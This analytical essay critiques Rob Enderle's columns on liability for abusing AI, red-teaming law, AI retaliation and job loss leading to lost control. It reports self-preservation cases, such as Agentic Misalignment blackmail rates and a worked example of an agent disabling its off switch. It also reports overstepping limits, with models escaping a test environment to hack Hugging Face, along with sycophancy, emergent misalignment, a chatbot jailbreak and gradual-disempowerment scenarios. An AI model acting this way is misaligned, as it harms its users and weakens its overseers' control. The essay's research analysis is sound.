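In early 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and users went to great lengths to make it behave badly. Enderle thought this was dangerous, and in TechNewsWorld's *Generative AI Is Immature* he set out who would pay for the consequences:

1. People can misuse any tool, including a typewriter or a screwdriver.
2. Automation makes the possible harm far greater.
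3. An AI can't go to jail, so liability will fall on whoever "programmed or influenced it to do harm". This includes people who cause harm by accident, much as the law holds people responsible for starting forest fires.
4. Because the harm could be so large, intentional abuse of an AI will eventually be illegal, if it isn't already.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third rests on "past rulings" that Enderle doesn't name, and "programmed or influenced" covers many people. In December 2023, a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Enderle's rule could hold responsible the man who influenced the chatbot, the dealer that put it on a public website, or OpenAI, which made the model behind it.

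Enderle's rule fits best when one person sets out to deceive others. In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025, even though this was an easy case for Enderle's rule. Enderle had written that elections would need new laws against deepfakes, and doubted that the laws then under discussion would be adequate.

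The rule fits badly when the AI harms the person who talked to it. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been using. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that a federal court in Florida allowed her claims of negligence and failure to warn to proceed in 2025, and that the parties later agreed to settle. A settlement doesn't establish who was legally at fault, but her claims were against the business rather than a user who had corrupted its product.

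Enderle's forest-fire comparison also depends on his assumption that chatbots learn from the people who talk to them, so that one person's abuse spreads to everyone. That was true of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages. But a user who provoked Bing's chatbot did not immediately change the model that everyone else was using, although developers may use saved conversations in later training.

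### A law that could punish testers

A law against abusing AI could also apply to *red-teaming*, which means deliberately provoking an AI system into bad behaviour to find its flaws. Red-teamers and vandals both provoke the system on purpose and may type the same words, so intent alone won't distinguish them.

Enderle barely distinguishes people who test AI for flaws from people who misuse it. He compares showing that an AI can misbehave to setting off atomic bombs to show that they are dangerous, and he reserves a special warning ("heaven help them") for people who cause a catastrophe as a joke or to prove that they can break an AI. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that companies sell AI before it is ready, since outside testing is one of the ways customers learn that a product isn't ready.

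Researchers have asked for the opposite of what Enderle predicts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argue that developers' terms of use already discourage independent testing, because testers may lose their accounts or face lawsuits. They propose that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They also propose that developers promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, with universities or other trusted bodies helping to decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

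In 2022 the US Department of Justice set a precedent in computer security by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, so a new criminal law of the kind Enderle expects would need its own exception for testers.

"Good faith" is also hard to define. A tester who publishes a working method for getting past a model's safeguards both warns its users and helps criminals. It would be safer to punish the damage than the provocation, and doing so would cover most of what Enderle fears. Someone who tampers with a system that other people rely on, or uses its output to hurt them, would break the law, while someone who provokes a chatbot and reports the result to its developer would not.

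### Two cases from 2026

In June 2026 US officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. The government responded with strict export controls, and Anthropic took its models offline entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The controls targeted the developer, whereas Enderle had expected the law to pursue whoever made the AI misbehave. The episode only partly tests his forecast, because he was writing about liability after a catastrophe and the government was trying to prevent one.

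The episode also shows that little of this is settled. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes what remains as a licensing system that officials deny exists and whose rules they seem to make up as they go. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If he is right, restricting one developer does little to stop criminals who can use another developer's model.

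The following month, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the European Union's AI regulators.

Enderle's rule applies to OpenAI here because he would hold people liable for accidents as well as abuse. But OpenAI was both developer and tester, so there was no outside abuser to punish, and the models broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to. A ban on abusing AI would not have prevented the break-in. A duty to contain dangerous tests and report escapes would have been more useful, but Enderle's liability argument does not include one.

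## How Enderle thinks people could lose control of AI

Enderle gives two explanations of how people and AI could become enemies. In early 2023 he argued that people who abuse AIs teach them to do harm and may provoke them into striking back. In January 2025 he argued that companies would replace so many workers with AI that workers and AIs would come into conflict. He hardly connects the two arguments, and they need separate tests because the first depends on how AIs learn and the second on what happens to people whose work nobody needs.

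### AIs as children

Enderle sets out the retaliation argument in *Generative AI Is Immature*, his TechNewsWorld column about people trying to make Microsoft's new Bing chatbot misbehave. He calls AIs "our society's children". He reasons that an abused child is likely to develop flaws, and that an AI treated the same way could do much more damage because it works faster and reaches more people.

Enderle thinks abusing an AI could go wrong in two ways. The AI may do the harm that people taught it, without any ill will. Or it may mature and treat its abusers as a threat, which he believes any intelligence would try to eliminate. It might only report them, but he thinks it could also punish them in ways that nobody can anticipate. He thinks an angry programmer might even build in such a response. He recommends protecting and nurturing AIs while they are young, and expects the law to hold people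 liable for provoking them.

The comparison with children rests partly on a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. ChatGPT had just scored as well as a nine-year-old. Michal Kosinski, the psychologist who ran the test, published a version with stricter tasks in 2024. The early ChatGPT model solved only 20% of them, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old. Models have improved a lot since then, but a high score on one mental skill is no reason to think a model develops the way a child does.

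### What Tay and Bing learned from their users

Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, fits Enderle's argument fairly well, because it learned from the people who talked to it. But some of its worst messages didn't require learning, since users could tell it to repeat what they said.

The Bing chatbot worked differently. A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The developer normally leaves them alone after release, and chatting doesn't change them. Within a conversation, the model also works from the text so far, so a user who hounds it for an hour may get hostile replies. The next user starts with a blank page. (Some newer assistants keep notes about each user, but the notes affect only that person's chats.)

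Microsoft addressed the problem in February 2023 by limiting each conversation to five exchanges, because long ones tended to confuse the chatbot. A similar fix would not work for a badly treated child, because ending a conversation would not undo the harm.

Users can affect later models, though. Bing's chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or manipulative. People posted these exchanges online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of other models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B began behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though they consider the actual harm small. This supports Enderle's view that AIs pick up bad habits from their dealings with people, but the habit spread through publicity, and Sydney's replies would have spread just as well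 if everyone had been polite to it.

Users can also teach a model to behave badly by rewarding what they like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### Danger without mistreatment

Enderle's claim that any intelligence defends itself has a well-known rebuttal. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI has no such instinct because it never needed to evolve.

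Many alignment researchers accept that AI systems may have no instinct to survive, but still worry that they could resist shutdown. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system may do so because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system is still running.

Suppose an AI agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, but one time in ten people switch it off first and it earns nothing. It averages 90 points if it leaves the off switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch. An agent that only maximizes points will disable the switch, even if people have treated it kindly.

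Developers could try to fix this by also awarding the agent 100 points for being switched off, so that it has no reason to touch the switch. But if the task is hard and the agent expects to succeed only 60% of the time, it will score higher on average by getting people to switch it off. Real models don't calculate their behaviour this neatly, but the example shows why developers can't simply add obedience at the end of development.

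Training may also reward the wrong thing, as it did for the imaginary shop's chatbot, which learned to close complaints without settling them. A weak model with the wrong goal is a nuisance, but its developer can retrain it. A capable model may hide the problem because retraining would get in the way of its goal, which is how misalignment could become loss of control.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, an AI agent with access to the company's email discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other options, so these figures don't predict how often an agent would attempt blackmail in a real office.

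The experiment supports Enderle's prediction that an AI may act against someone who threatens it. But the threat was an ordinary business decision, and nobody had abused the agent. In another scenario, some models leaked company secrets because the company's new goals conflicted with their own, even though nobody had threatened to replace them. Similarly, AI agents left their test environments or hacked outside systems during tests in 2026. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) attributes this to the agents pursuing goals in ways their developers had not intended, rather than to revenge.

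The closest real case to retaliation also came in early 2026. David Krueger, an AI researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes in Fortune (2026) that an AI agent published an attack on a software engineer after he rejected its code, which is hardly abuse. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which told it not to back down when challenged, and these explain the attack better than a grudge does.

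### The films tell a different story

Enderle supports the retaliation argument mostly with fiction. He cites *Westworld*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *The Terminator*, *The Animatrix*, *I, Robot* and the novel *Robopocalypse*. He calls some of these scenarios more fanciful than realistic, and he offers no real case of an AI taking revenge.

The stories don't all support him either. *Westworld* and *The Animatrix* are about machines that people have mistreated. But in *Robopocalypse*, an AI called Archos decides that its mission of preserving life requires it to wipe out mankind, according to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Robopocalypse*. The computer in *I, Robot* takes over to protect people from themselves. In *Colossus*, machines that people had put in charge of nuclear weapons take over through what Fierce Network's *Where is your AI off switch now?* calls a "steady, logical consolidation"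 of power. The last three stories are about goals that went wrong, which is much closer to what alignment researchers fear than to a machine reacting to mistreatment.

Films about hostile machines can also mislead policymakers. An article from NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warns against assuming that machines have human motives, and points out that technology has harmed people by following simple goals that humans assigned. A government that expects machines to be hostile may overlook one that causes harm by doing what its training rewarded.

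### Where upbringing does matter

Enderle's comparison with children fits developers better than users. Developers shape a model's character, and a model that learns harmful behavior in one subject can show it well outside that subject.

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that called for AIs to enslave humans. On a broader set of questions, about 6% were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

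They also trained a model on the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment apparently depended on whether the examples showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was helping, not on the code itself.

Other researchers have produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so a company could test a model on a few topics and miss it.

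The experiment by Betley and colleagues is probably the best evidence for Enderle's claim that teaching an AI one bad habit can make it harmful in general. But they changed the model's parameters, which someone cannot do by shouting at a chatbot. The worry about being bad parents therefore applies to people who train models, including companies that adapt a model to their own data.

Training on good examples can also improve a model's behaviour in other situations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those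 in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate checks of its behaviour.

Enderle had a point about nurturing AIs, although he meant that users should treat them kindly, while Kutasov and colleagues changed what the models learned in training. If stories about well-behaved AIs help, stories about vengeful ones may do some harm, and columns that predict an AI uprising could end up in training data too.

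Anthropic has also given Claude a mild version of the self-protection that Enderle predicted. Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to end a conversation in Anthropic's chat apps if a user is persistently abusive or keeps asking for harmful content. They are supposed to do this only as a last resort, and not when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat immediately.

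Anthropic added the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. It is unsure whether Claude can suffer, but in tests before release Claude Opus 4 showed what looked like distress when users kept asking for harmful content. This concern is a reason to treat AIs decently even if we don't fear them. The feature also isn't evidence of retaliation, since Anthropic added it and Claude can only use it to leave a conversation.

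### From replaced workers to conflict

In *Do We Need to Redefine Ethics for AI?*, written before the Bing chatbot appeared, Enderle (2022) divides AI into systems that enhance people's work and systems that replace people. He argues that systems that replace people are easier to build, because an AI that works alone only has to copy what a worker does, while one that helps people has to deal with users who differ in language, skills and interests.

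He also blames attitudes to cheating. An artist had just won a competition with an AI-made picture, which caused general outrage, and schools were punishing students who used AI to write papers. He argues that if people who work with AI get into trouble while an AI that works alone does not, the market will move towards AI that works alone. His other example is self-driving cars. In tests, Intel found that passengers felt more stress when the car had controls for a human driver, because they didn't know whether they would suddenly have to take over.

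This argument is original, and its point about design is good. Its point about cheating is weaker outside schools and competitions, because employers seldom mind if an employee uses AI to write a report.

By May 2024 Enderle was predicting massive unemployment. In TechNewsWorld's *Human-Centered AI and How To Prevent Widespread Future Unemployment*, he accepts that earlier industrial revolutions eventually created enough new jobs, though often too late for older workers. He thinks AI is different because companies are now building replacements for whole employees, such as the software agent Devin. New kinds of jobs may not help, since a company could set up an AI in hours to do them instead of spending years retraining people. He then asks who would buy the goods companies produce, since AIs and robots have no income.

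In his January 2025 BigDATAwire column, Enderle predicts that AGI, as OpenAI defines it, will do people's jobs. Without something like a universal income, he foresees "a lot of very upset homeless unemployable people". If companies don't change course, he expects increasing conflict between workers and AIs that will end badly for both.

He illustrates this with "The Brain Center at Whipple's", a 1964 episode of *The Twilight Zone*. A factory owner replaces his workers with a machine, a dismissed foreman attacks it, and the owner eventually loses his own job to a robot. Enderle should have given the ending more attention, because it suggests that people who decide to automate may also lose their power.

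### AI that makes employees better

Enderle's remedy is to build AI that improves employees. He thinks replacing people should come last among the uses of AI. In the 2025 column, he wants AI to warn employees when their skills are going out of date, plan their careers and retraining, and take over forms and status reports. In the 2024 column, he recommends Manhattan 2, a project by the company FutureLab to support start-ups whose AI puts employees first. He also praises Level Ex, which trains doctors with video games. He says its games can teach a doctor in two hours what normally takes a year or two.

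He gives no evidence for that figure, and doctors already have years of training to build on. But even if everyone could retrain in an afternoon, employers would still compare costs. Faster training won't save a retrained clerk's job if the clerk costs $30 an hour and an AI system does the work equally well for $3.

Enderle's remedy works as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after computers overtook the best players, a human with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but the programs improved until the human had little to add. Other jobs may last much longer, especially where customers want to deal with a person, but training employees better doesn't remove the incentive to replace them.

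### Losing jobs and losing control

Mass unemployment and loss of control are different events, and either could happen without the other.

| | People keep their jobs | People lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | An accountant uses AI to check invoices, and her firm can switch it off. | Voters tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, and can change the tax at the next election. |
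| **People lose control** | Offices are full, but nobody can stop the AI agents that run the power grid. | AI does the work and runs the government, which no longer needs its citizens. |

Enderle goes from lost jobs to conflict without explaining how people would lose the ability to correct or stop AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which capable AI spreads, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. The paper classes this as a gradual loss of control, but people could be poor and still be able to correct or stop AI.

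Kulveit and colleagues supply the missing steps by arguing that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. If AI can fill these roles, people will still have votes and legal rights, but those in power will have less reason to respect them.

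People could lose control of AI even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Companies would hand more decisions to AI because their competitors did, and governments would do the same to keep up with rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer Enderle's question about who would buy the goods. He assumes that an economy without paid workers would run out of customers. They think it could keep growing by serving AI systems, for example by building ever more computing centres, while people control a shrinking share of its resources. A shortage of human customers therefore wouldn't necessarily stop companies from replacing workers.

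A universal income would keep people fed, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on them. Rising pay would not prove that all is well either. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

The weakest point of these loss-of-control scenarios is that they include so little human resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they treat people almost as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI may be better at organising, since many are skilled professionals.

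Jedlička's objection helps Enderle's case, because Enderle at least expects people to fight back. But Jedlička imagines a struggle between people who live off the AI industry and people who have lost out to it. That is more plausible than Enderle's war between workers and AIs, because a dismissed clerk would blame the employer who dismissed her. AIs would be involved mainly if someone used them as guards or spies.

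Conflict might even help people keep control. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed them. A strike by workers nobody needs would achieve much less. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that a government with AI surveillance and automated police could stop protests before they started. If they are right, the unrest that Enderle wants to avoid would be most useful early, while employers and governments still depend on the people protesting.
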